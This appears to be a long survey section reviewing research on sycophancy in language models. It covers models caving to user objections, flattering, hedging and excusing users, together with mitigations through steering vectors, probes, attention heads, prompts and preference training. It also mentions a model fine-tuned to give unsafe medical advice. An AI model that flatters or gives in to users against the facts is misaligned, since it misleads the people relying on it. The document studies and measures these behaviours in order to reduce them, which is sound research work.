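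Sycophantic agreement may itself come in more than one kind. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the paper's conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects with a phrase like "No, that's not right." The model then either holds its position or gives in.

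A probe was trained and a steering vector built on each kind of conversation, then both were tested on the other kind. The steering figures are the full range over which the sycophancy rate moved between subtracting the vector and adding it.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B: same kind | Other kind | Llama 3.1 8B: same kind | Other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
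| Probe trained on opinions (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Vector built from facts (points) | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
| Vector built from opinions (points) | 80 | 64 | 59 | 11 |

In Gemma, the opinion and factual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each had a large effect on caving about both opinions and facts. In Llama, their similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed caving on opinions by 59 points but caving on facts by only 11, and the factual vector had a fairly weak effect on both. Using the opinion vector on Llama could therefore leave most of its factual caving in place, while doing the same in Gemma would probably reduce both kinds.

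The probes are weaker evidence than the steering because they may have learned little more than how each model phrases an apology. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama.

Baez and colleagues also tested whether two vectors reduce sycophancy more than one. In Llama, a single vector built from both kinds of example reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%, at settings where the replies remained usable. Applying the two vectors together, each with its own strength, reduced them to 9% and 7%. The improvement on opinions is sizeable, but two adjustable strengths give many more combinations to search, so some improvement was likely to appear by chance. The team also reports the two minimums separately, so it is unclear whether any one setting achieves both.

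### From open flattery to hedged agreement

Reducing one kind of sycophancy can also leave a different mix of failures. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2025), in *Beacon*, wrote 420 prompts, mostly about personal, ethical and social questions, each with a well-reasoned answer and a sycophantic one. The model has to pick the better answer. They sort the wrong choices into four kinds:

- emotional framing, which offers comfort in place of analysis
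- tone penalty, where the model prefers a smoother answer to a more direct one
- fluency bias, where it prefers polished but shallow writing
- hedged sycophancy, which avoids disagreement through cautious or vague wording

In one example of hedged sycophancy, an exhausted employee asks whether working late every night is really the only way to prove commitment, as their manager believes. The reply partly agrees with the manager and suggests a middle ground.

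In the May 2026 revision, the team steered Qwen2.5 7B with a single difference-of-means vector and tested it on 45 items. Accuracy rose from 66.67% to 75.76%, while hedged sycophancy grew from 26.67% to 63.64% of the remaining failures. The percentages appear to correspond to these counts (34 correct answers would actually be 75.56%, so the published figure is probably a slip):

| | Correct | Emotional framing | Fluency bias | Hedged sycophancy | Tone penalty |
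|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Steered | 34 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

The large change in percentages reflects only three more hedged failures. Even without them, the hedged share would have risen to 50%, because the other kinds of failure fell from 11 to 4. The gain in accuracy is just as uncertain. If steering corrected four answers and spoiled none, four changes in the same direction would still happen by chance one time in eight. If it also spoiled some answers, the evidence is weaker still. The model under test also labels its own failures. Because it only chooses between prepared answers, the experiment can't show whether steering makes a model write hedged replies.

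The original version of the paper used Llama 3.1 8B, also on 45 items, and found a similar but smaller shift. Hedged failures rose from about two to four as accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.4%. In that version, the team also grouped the activations from wrong choices into clusters, built a vector for each, and steered every new prompt with the vector for the nearest cluster. Accuracy reached 68.9%, two more correct answers than with one vector, and there were still four hedged failures.

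However, that version compared answers by the average of the model's raw scores for every possible next token after each one. Adding the same amount to every score changes that average without changing any probability, so the average is a poor guide to which answer the model prefers. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this method is only a simple heuristic.

Steering could still plausibly increase hedging. If most of the failures used to build a vector are openly comforting replies, the vector will mainly point away from open comfort, and cautious evasion may lie in a different direction. The non-committal answers from steered models in Panickssery's and Raj's examples fit this explanation. Testing it would require scoring a few hundred free-form replies separately for flattery and hedging.

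### Prompts that overcorrected

Pandey and colleagues tested prompts on a different set of 75 items. They wrote a long instruction for each model, aimed at its most common failures. Of the nine models that reliably answered in the required format, one improved, two stayed the same and six got worse.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 93.3% |
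| Mistral 7B | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3% | 61.3% |

The prompts increased the failures they targeted. Llama's prompt told it to penalise emotional validation, but its emotional failures rose from about 5 to 11. Gemma's prompt told it to penalise hedging, but its hedged failures rose from 3 to 8, and its tone failures rose from 1 to 15. The team had designed the prompts from failures on the same 75 items, which should have made the prompts more effective.

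The wording of Gemma's prompt may explain some of the damage. It called for "zero tolerance" and listed "it depends" and "consider both sides" as evasive phrases, but the better answer to an ethical question often covers both sides. A short request to judge the reasoning might have done less harm, but the study did not include one.

The paper concludes that prompting is brittle and steering is more promising, but its results can't support that ranking because the prompts and steering vectors were never tested on the same items. In the revision, they were also tested on different models.

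### Choosing features that rise with sycophancy

The features of a sparse autoencoder offer another way to use more than one direction, but it is difficult to choose which ones to change. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite a neutral reply three times, making it more sycophantic each time, and did the same in the opposite direction. They kept only features whose average activation never fell from one step to the next. For example, they would reject a feature with averages of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 because it falls from 0.8 to 0.2. To reduce sycophancy, they either set the chosen features to zero or pushed them down.

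On 50 scenarios, the best of the method's ten versions scored 0.33 on three of ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy, where lower is better, the same as the better of two system prompts. A persona vector scored 0.43, and features chosen by comparing sycophantic and neutral replies scored 0.45 or 0.47. The method's advantage over a single vector is uncertain because scores varied widely between scenarios and the ten versions ranged from 0.33 to 0.48.

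Those three measures are validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Bohacek and colleagues combine them into one score, so readers cannot tell whether the method reduces all three or mainly one. Across the rewriting steps, open flattery and over-eagerness rose sharply, while subtler signs of sycophancy rose less and not always steadily. The selection may therefore favour features for obvious flattery.

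Their example of success, a reply they count as free of all three kinds of sycophancy, is a hedge. A liberal politician asks whether offensive speech is a major problem or not a problem. The steered model answers that it is "more like C", which wasn't one of the options, then calls for balance and asks what the user thinks.

### Scaling a whole subspace

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, replace the single vector with 100 or 150 directions. They took 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, where answering "A" was sycophantic in one and honest in the other, and recorded the difference in activations for each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the directions in which these differences varied most. At each token, the method splits the activation, measured from a fixed average $\mu$, into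 the part $u$ that lies along those directions and the remainder $r$, and rescales them by different amounts:

$$h' = \mu + \beta^2 u + \beta r$$

At $\beta = 1$ nothing changes. If $u$ has size 2 and $r$ has size 4, then $\beta = 1.5$ raises $u$ to 4.5 and $r$ to 6, so $u$ grows from half the size of $r$ to three quarters. The method enlarges whatever is already there instead of pushing towards honesty. Chen and colleagues observe that a larger $\beta$ makes answers more honest but do not claim to know why.

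The experiments tested three models on three sets of questions, nine combinations in all. The table gives the average of the largest changes in each combination, in percentage points, and the rank correlation between the setting and the share of honest answers.

| Method | Fall in sycophantic answers | Rise in honest answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA scaling | 15.4 | 13.5 | +0.92 |
| CAA vector | 13.2 | 8.2 | −0.12 |
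| Worked examples in the prompt | 13.4 | 11.7 | +0.46 |

PCA scaling reduced sycophancy only about two points more than the others. Its main advantage was that its effect changed predictably with the setting. The single vector could be very unpredictable. On mathematics questions in Gemma 2 9B, adding it at full strength and subtracting it at full strength both cut sycophantic answers from 57.1% to 18.6%. Honest answers rose by 21.4 points both times, so nearly half of the lost sycophantic answers became other wrong answers or refusals. The correlation for prompting means less because the examples at both ends of its scale showed honest behaviour, so there was no reason to expect a steady trend.

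That predictability depends heavily on the method's design. Changing the exponent on $\beta$ for the main part from 2 to 1.5 lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.32, and using a different number of directions lowered it to 0.09, so the method may need careful retuning for each new model.

Chen and colleagues also did not show that using many directions controls different kinds of sycophancy more evenly. In all three sets of questions, the user suggested an answer, and none measured praise. They did test free-form replies about opinions and personal conflicts, with 30 examples of each. Honesty generally rose with $\beta$, but they excluded replies that the judge found unclear, so a model that switched from flattering users to hedging could have scored as more honest.

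## Attention heads or a single direction: where steering works

Chen and colleagues scaled 100 or more directions, but they intervened in the residual stream, as most of the studies so far have. A developer can also intervene in the components that write to the residual stream. Each transformer layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. If a few heads cause most of the caving, steering only those heads might leave more of the model unchanged.

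### Choosing heads with a probe

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a TruthfulQA question, the user doubted the answer and asked if the model was sure, and the model answered again.

The team trained a separate probe on each component. From the component's activation $h$, the probe estimates the probability that the model caved:

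$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe's accuracy on new conversations measures how well the component's activations predict caving, and $w$ can also be used as a steering direction. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLPs. Probes on individual heads had high accuracy only for a small group in the middle layers. Genadi and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and steered the top ones away from caving, varying the number of heads and the steering strength.

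The table shows how often each model gave up a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one. The paper does not report the correction rate, but it can be calculated from the accuracy figures. With its heads steered, for example, Gemma first answered 54.8% of questions correctly and kept 65.6% of those answers, or 35.9% of all questions. It ended with 53.6% correct, so the other 17.7 points must be wrong answers it corrected, which is 39% of its initial mistakes.

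| Intervention | Gemma: caving | Gemma: self-correction | Llama: caving | Llama: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 24% | 51.7% | 25% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 30% | 37.5% | 28% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 34% | 44.2% | 21% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 23% | 44.4% | 21% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 30% | 42.7% | 17% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 39% | 25.0% | 22% |

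Steering the heads was the only intervention that reduced caving in both models. It left self-correction roughly unchanged in Llama and raised it in Gemma. This is a much better result than that of Lee's vector, which removed self-correction along with caving.

The Gemma result could easily be chance, though. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would make the fall from 40.7% to 34.4% a change from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90. Llama's fall, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much less likely to be chance. Some of it may come from disturbing the heads in any direction, since a random direction lowered caving by 9 points.

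The system prompt told the models to stay truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements. In Llama, it also made the first answers more accurate, so the model ended with 48.2% of its answers correct, against 49.3% when its attention heads were steered. In Gemma, the prompt raised initial accuracy by 10 points but had no effect on caving, and steering the heads gave better final accuracy (53.6% against 48.1%).

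Head steering also lost much of its advantage on new questions. On MMLU, Llama's caving fell from 63.9% to 58.8% with steering and to 58.3% with the system prompt. On ARC-Challenge, it fell from 53.4% to 46.7% with steering and to 49.6% with the prompt. Gemma's caving fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but by less than a point on ARC-Challenge. A developer with access to the weights might still prefer steering, but these results aren't strong evidence for choosing it over a one-paragraph prompt.

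Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology while the model wrote its second answer. The 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. This fits the success of SPAE, which directly reduces attention to the user's pressure. It also suggests that the probes may be accurate because they detect phrases like "My apologies" rather than a decision to cave, since the paper's example conversations include the model's second reply.

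### A good probe can be a poor steering vector

Genadi and colleagues always steered with the probe's weights, so steering the residual stream may have worked poorly because of the direction they used rather than the location. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) showed in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the direction that best detects a property is often not the one that best changes it.

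Suppose an activation has two numbers, and both are 2 higher on average when the model caves than when it holds, so the difference of means is $\Delta\mu$ = (2, 2). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1. A good probe gives less weight to the noisier number. If the two vary independently, dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of (0.5, 2). Steering along (0.5, 2) would mostly change the second number, even though caving involves equal changes in both.

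Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances within the groups, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the variances matter less. With $\lambda = 0$, the example gives (0.5, 2), and with a very large $\lambda$ the direction becomes parallel to (2, 2). They steered the residual stream of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared the directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

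The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker did not test caving, but their results make it risky to conclude from Genadi and colleagues' table that the residual stream is the wrong place to steer. Lee's difference-of-means vector acted on the residual stream and stopped the caving, though not selectively.

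### Checking that a direction exists

Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a model's activations show that it is about to give in to a user's objection. They read the residual stream at the last token before the model's second reply, so their probe could not rely on an apology in that reply. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The user objected to each answer in four separate conversations, with a different objection in each: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or an appeal to what other people think.

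To build the direction, they used every question on which the model caved in some conversations and held firm in others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it caved, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing within a question prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones.

They checked the result in three ways. First, they tested the direction only on questions they had not used to build it. They held out whole questions rather than single conversations because the four conversations about each question begin identically, so a probe could recognise the question. Second, they shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the whole procedure 20 times to measure the AUROC expected by chance. The real score had to exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.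 Third, they used the same procedure to look for a direction that certainly exists, the one that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70.

The pilot direction came from only 13 questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.53 on left-out questions, which was within the range for shuffled labels. It had also scored between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which is suspicious because a real signal would probably be clearer in some layers than in others. As the sample grew to 355 conversations, even the score on the data used to build the direction fell to 0.62.

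With all the data, the best AUROC on left-out questions was 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. Shuffled labels in Qwen gave a mean AUROC of 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The threshold was two standard deviations above that mean, or 0.574, and the real direction barely passed it. Llama's direction did not reach its threshold of 0.581. Both AUROCs were far below 0.70, while the control direction scored 1.000 in both models.

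This is good evidence that neither model has a strong single direction for caving at that position, but caving could still be represented in particular heads, in several directions together, or in a nonlinear pattern. The representation could also appear only in larger models, or only once the model starts writing.

### Larger models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, repeated the test on eight models. Three reached 0.70: Qwen2.5 7B (0.778), Qwen2.5 14B (0.720) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.710). The other five, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, did not.

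They then removed the direction from three of the models while the models were running, by cancelling the part of the activation that lay along it at every layer, much as CAST does to a steering vector. Unlike subtracting a steering vector, this method has no strength to tune. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals for the change.

| Model | AUROC | Caving before | Change (points) |
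|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the better a direction works as a probe, the more removing it reduces caving. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since the interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen 7B. Llama's result is more informative because its interval rules out a reduction that large. Even in Qwen 7B, nearly three quarters of the caving remained. The test also covered only questions the model had first answered correctly, so it can't show whether removing the direction also reduced self-correction.

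The team also probed every attention head separately. Because some of the hundreds of heads could score well by chance, they compared the best head in the real data with the best head in each shuffled dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models Genadi and colleagues had steered, the best head scored 0.650, just below the threshold of 0.655. This suggests that the heads carry little usable warning before the reply begins. It doesn't contradict the earlier steering result, because the two teams read the heads at different points in the conversation.

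Several heads passed in the larger models, but the scan also revealed a flaw in the design there. In Qwen 7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer beat their own shuffled-label thresholds, although heads that early process little more than the words of the prompt and can't encode whether the model will cave. This is probably because each question had only one conversation per type of objection. For any given question, caving and holding therefore always followed different objections, and the probe could partly tell them apart by the wording. Directions built separately for each type of objection all pointed broadly the same way, so wording is probably not the whole signal.

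### When examples disagree about the direction

A behaviour may also not correspond to a single direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions, each about a different behaviour. On average the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

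Steerable behaviours differed from the others most clearly in how well their training examples agreed. If two pairs of examples give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), which is close to both. But if they give (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), which misses most of what changed in either pair. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects on behaviours whose examples disagreed in this way.

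Steering also worked better when the vector separated the positive examples clearly from the negative ones. Braun and colleagues measured this with

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Groups whose averages are 4 apart have a $d'$ of 4 if each has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 if each has a standard deviation of 4. This may be why Bas and Novak found no relationship between steerability and how far apart the examples lay, since distance alone ignores the spread. They also scored free-form answers, while Braun and colleagues scored only the choice between two options.

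Changing the prompts used to collect the examples did not solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that often pointed in different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86), yet the vectors steered about equally well, and the same behaviours remained difficult to steer. Braun's longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), concludes that a single added vector is too simple for many behaviours. Poor examples could also produce scattered differences, so disagreement among the differences is a reason to doubt a vector but does not prove that the behaviour lacks a direction.

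### Copying heads from an undamaged model

An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 copied activations from one model to another instead of using a steering direction. The author started with a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The author ran this model and the original on the same prompt, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at selected attention heads with the original's.

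The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices. It first tested each candidate alone on multiple-choice medical questions, then combined the promising ones, keeping each addition only if the medical score improved and a science score stayed within a limit. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices, even though the LoRA training had changed the MLPs. Where training changed the weights was therefore a poor guide to where steering would work.

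An LLM judge then rated written answers to 36 new questions, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety system prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

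Copying the heads nearly restored the original behaviour. In a similarly trained Llama 3.1 8B, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. Examples in the prompt also worked surprisingly well, much better than an instruction to be safe, so a weak result from one system prompt is little evidence of how well prompting works in general.

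The table doesn't show whether heads are a better place to intervene than the residual stream. The copied heads received new activations for each prompt from a model that already answered safely, while the single direction was the same for every prompt. A fairer test would also copy the residual stream activations, or apply fixed vectors to the 17 heads. Copying heads also requires an undamaged version of the model. A developer who wants to remove a side effect of fine-tuning usually has one, but may not have one for removing flattery that the model learned in its original training.

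The author also added the harmful direction to the original model. This eliminated the model's preference for the safe answer on multiple-choice questions, but had a weaker effect on its written answers. Of 15 written answers, 9 were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 with a random direction of the same size. Two were unsafe, compared with one with the random direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a much stronger effect in another model, where adding one direction made up to 50% of replies misaligned, so the weak effect on written answers may not be general. The mismatch between the two kinds of test is still worrying, because many of the sycophancy studies rely on two-option questions.

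### Where a trait shows and where it acts

In the second half of the forum experiment, the author studied sycophancy in an ordinary chat model. Probes at layer 21 most clearly separated prompts that encouraged sycophancy from prompts that discouraged it. To find the layers that caused the behaviour, the author damaged one component at a time by storing its weights at very low precision, then compared the drop in sycophancy with the drop in performance on science questions.

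The MLP at layer 18 and the attention heads at layer 14 mattered most for sycophancy. Damaging that MLP cut sycophantic choices from 97% to 44%, but it also lowered the science score by 25 points. The author estimates that about six layers separate where the trait was easiest to read from where it acted. A late layer can clearly encode something that earlier layers have already computed, so the layer with the most accurate probe may be too late for efficient intervention.

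Switching off nine heads and three MLP slices, mostly in the earlier region, reduced sycophantic choices from 97% to 78%. Agreeableness stayed at 99% and the science score fell by 3 points. The intervention was fairly selective, but it removed only about a fifth of the trait. The search also found three heads in the first layer with even larger effects on sycophancy. They passed the science check, so a developer who checked only capability would have accepted them, but switching off any one of them cut agreeableness to between 51% and 82%.

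### What "localized" can mean

Researchers who say that a disposition is localized in part of a network may mean that it can be detected there, that changing that part changes the behaviour, or that changing that part affects nothing else. These are separate claims, and a developer who wants to remove the disposition needs the last one to be true.

A signal that a probe can read from a model's activations may play no part in the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features and compares those that a probe relies on with those that influence the model's output. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the output, while removing features that both used changed both. A probe for flattery could therefore indicate that an intervention had worked while the model continued to flatter people.

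Removing a component and watching what happens may not establish whether it causes a behaviour, because other components may take over. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the combined effect of removing six important sycophancy heads was only about a fifth of the sum of their separate effects. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found something similar in Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Restoring the normal activations of a set of heads could undo the effect of a misleading prompt, but disabling the same heads did not reliably change the behaviour. Most of this research uses small models, which may make dispositions look easier to locate than they are.

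Even a clear cause may overlap with something useful. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a type of error in medical question answering that probes could detect but steering did not fix. About 88% of the signal overlapped with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

Across twelve models, Pandey found that many of the heads most active when a user stated a false belief were also among the most active when the model judged a false statement in isolation. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, one of the smaller models, raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements stayed at about 70%. These heads seem to reduce sycophancy, so a developer who found them with a sycophancy probe and disabled them would make the problem much worse. On matters of opinion, the model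 used many of the same heads, but they wrote in an almost perpendicular direction, so a correct list of heads would not be enough to specify an intervention.

Fine-tuning does not require the developer to find the right heads, but it may leave the underlying signal in place. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy with DPO and LoRA. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B, yet a probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements about as well as before. If the signal indicates that the user is wrong, a developer would want to keep it and change only how the model responds to it. Pandey worries that the link between detecting an error and agreeing with it may also survive, in which case a different prompt could bring the sycophancy back.

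## Personal advice: prompts, preference training and neutral answers

Ma and colleagues built their training pairs from questions with right answers. Requests for personal advice have none, so a developer must first decide how often a model should side with the user. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, which measures models' advice against what people said about the same problems. They used it to test prompts and supervised fine-tuning.

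### A prompt that blamed everyone more

One test used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In half of the posts, the top comment had blamed the poster. Each model had to give only a verdict. The most effective of five prompting strategies was to ask for "direct advice, even if critical". It raised the combined score for six of eight models, and no strategy helped the other two. The table shows how often those six models excused a poster whom the top comment had blamed, and how often they blamed a poster whom it had cleared.

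| Model | Wrongly excused | Wrongly blamed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% | 72% → 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% | 71% → 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% | 65% → 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% → 28% | 21% → 61% | 57% → 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% → 17% | 44% → 66% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% | 64% → 57% |

On average, the prompt nearly halved how often the models wrongly excused someone and doubled how often they wrongly blamed someone, so accuracy stayed at about 65%. The prompt made the models more likely to blame people in general, but mostly didn't improve their ability to tell who deserved it.

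Asking the models to think step by step made nearly all of them worse. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled posts did not improve the Llama models either. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the team trained the models to classify posts, with no examples of good advice.

### Instructions, steering and DPO on written advice

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, a later version of the same paper, scored written replies on three measures. Validation means comforting the user, indirectness means offering loose suggestions in place of clear guidance, and framing means accepting the assumptions in the question. Each score is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies, in percentage points, so zero means that the model behaves like people on average. These are the scores on open-ended advice questions:

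| Model and method | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | +56 | +78 | +34 |
| GPT-4o, instruction | +71 | −14 | −58 |
| GPT-4o, question rewritten in the third person | +45 | +60 | +23 |
| Llama 8B, unchanged | +59 | +73 | +30 |
| Llama 8B, steered towards truthfulness | +56 | +75 | +32 |
| Llama 8B, DPO on validation | −12 | +36 | +27 |
| Llama 8B, DPO on indirectness | +6 | −4 | +18 |
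| Llama 8B, DPO on framing | +53 | +67 | +32 |

When the team told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models dropped these behaviours even where people had used them. The team therefore added "when it is appropriate to do so" to the instruction in the table. With that clause, GPT-4o comforted users more than before. It also challenged the premise of almost every question, whereas people accepted the premise about 60% of the time. For the earlier version of the paper, the team read GPT-4o's prompted replies and found its challenges superficial compared with those in human advice.

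DPO did much better on two of the measures. For each question, the team preferred a comforting reply if the human adviser had offered comfort and a plainer one if not, so the training taught the model when to comfort and when not to. Training on indirectness also brought validation close to the human level. Training on framing brought no improvement. Cheng and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that comfort and vagueness are mostly matters of wording, while questioning a premise requires thinking about the user's situation. That would explain why a model can learn the first two from paired replies more easily than the third.

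The steered models were public versions of Llama that other researchers had steered towards truthful answers. The 8B version was no less socially sycophantic than the original. The 70B version comforted users much less (+18, down from +56) but accepted their framing about as often as before. Reducing factual sycophancy may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy in personal advice.

### Letting the people affected veto an answer

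Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* that models side with users partly because their training ignores the other people their advice affects. Their method, PlurPO, builds preference pairs by simulating those people and needs no human labels or stronger model. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA and used a frozen copy of the model to simulate the other people.

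In one example, a busy researcher asks whether to let an AI write their conference reviews. The frozen copy lists people with a stake in the matter and keeps three: the people whose papers are under review, the conference's area chair and the researcher's partner. The model in training then writes ten replies, some normally, some from the viewpoint of each of these three, and some after rewriting the question from another person's perspective. Without this variety, a model that usually sides with the user would produce few frank replies to learn from.

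The frozen copy next labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It also plays the user and each of the three other people, and decides whether that person would veto the reply. For example, the authors would probably veto a reply that tells the researcher to prioritise self-care. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the preferred one in a pair, and a reply that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected one, so a majority cannot outvote the person whom the advice would hurt.

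The training loss for a pair adds one term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log p(y^+)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, with $m$ as the margin between the two replies. The second term penalises the model if the preferred reply $y^+$ becomes unlikely, which can happen with DPO alone. Dividing by $|y^+|$, the reply's length in tokens, keeps long replies from dominating the loss. If the average log probability per token is −0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4.

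### Results on four datasets

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained and tested models on four kinds of prompt, with 1,000 test prompts of each kind. The figures below are averages over several models, and the target in every row is zero.

| Prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | Gap between the model's endorsement rate and people's | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Plans to cause harm | Endorsement rate | 34.4% | 3.4% |
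| Conflicts where the forum blamed the user | Model excuses the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side | Model excuses both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

They compared PlurPO with five prompting methods: "Be critical", an instruction not to be sycophantic, a request for honesty, a request to look for misconceptions first, and rewriting the post in the third person. None matched PlurPO across all four datasets. The prompted models also often failed to answer the user, for instance by criticising the post's grammar instead. The team resampled such replies up to five times for every method, so the published scores do not reflect a failure that real users would have seen.

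The team separately tested a sixth prompt, a single sentence asking the model to consider the people whom the user's behaviour might affect. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the endorsement rate for harmful plans from 52.3% to 12.7%, while PlurPO lowered it to 2.8%. On general advice, the prompt lowered the rate from 82.6% to 68.1% and PlurPO lowered it to 48.6%, close to the human rate of 49.6%. The prompt therefore achieved about 80% of PlurPO's reduction on harmful plans and about 43% on general advice.

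The team also searched automatically for better prompts and found none that beat the original. But the search targeting the overall endorsement rate stopped after ten proposals, and the sentence about affected people had already moved that rate in the right direction, so a more thorough search would probably have found a better prompt.

Two further experiments suggest that the simulated vetoes matter. Training Qwen3-8B on its choices when it simply picked the reply it preferred from each pair raised its endorsement rate on general advice to 88.9%. Using DPO to match the stance of the human reply to each question also raised the rate, to 89.4%, even though the model learned to rank its training pairs perfectly.

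In the first round of training, 85% of the replies that openly endorsed the user drew a veto from at least one simulated person, as did 84% of those that openly challenged the user, so the simulated people did not simply reward criticism.

### What the endorsement rate counts

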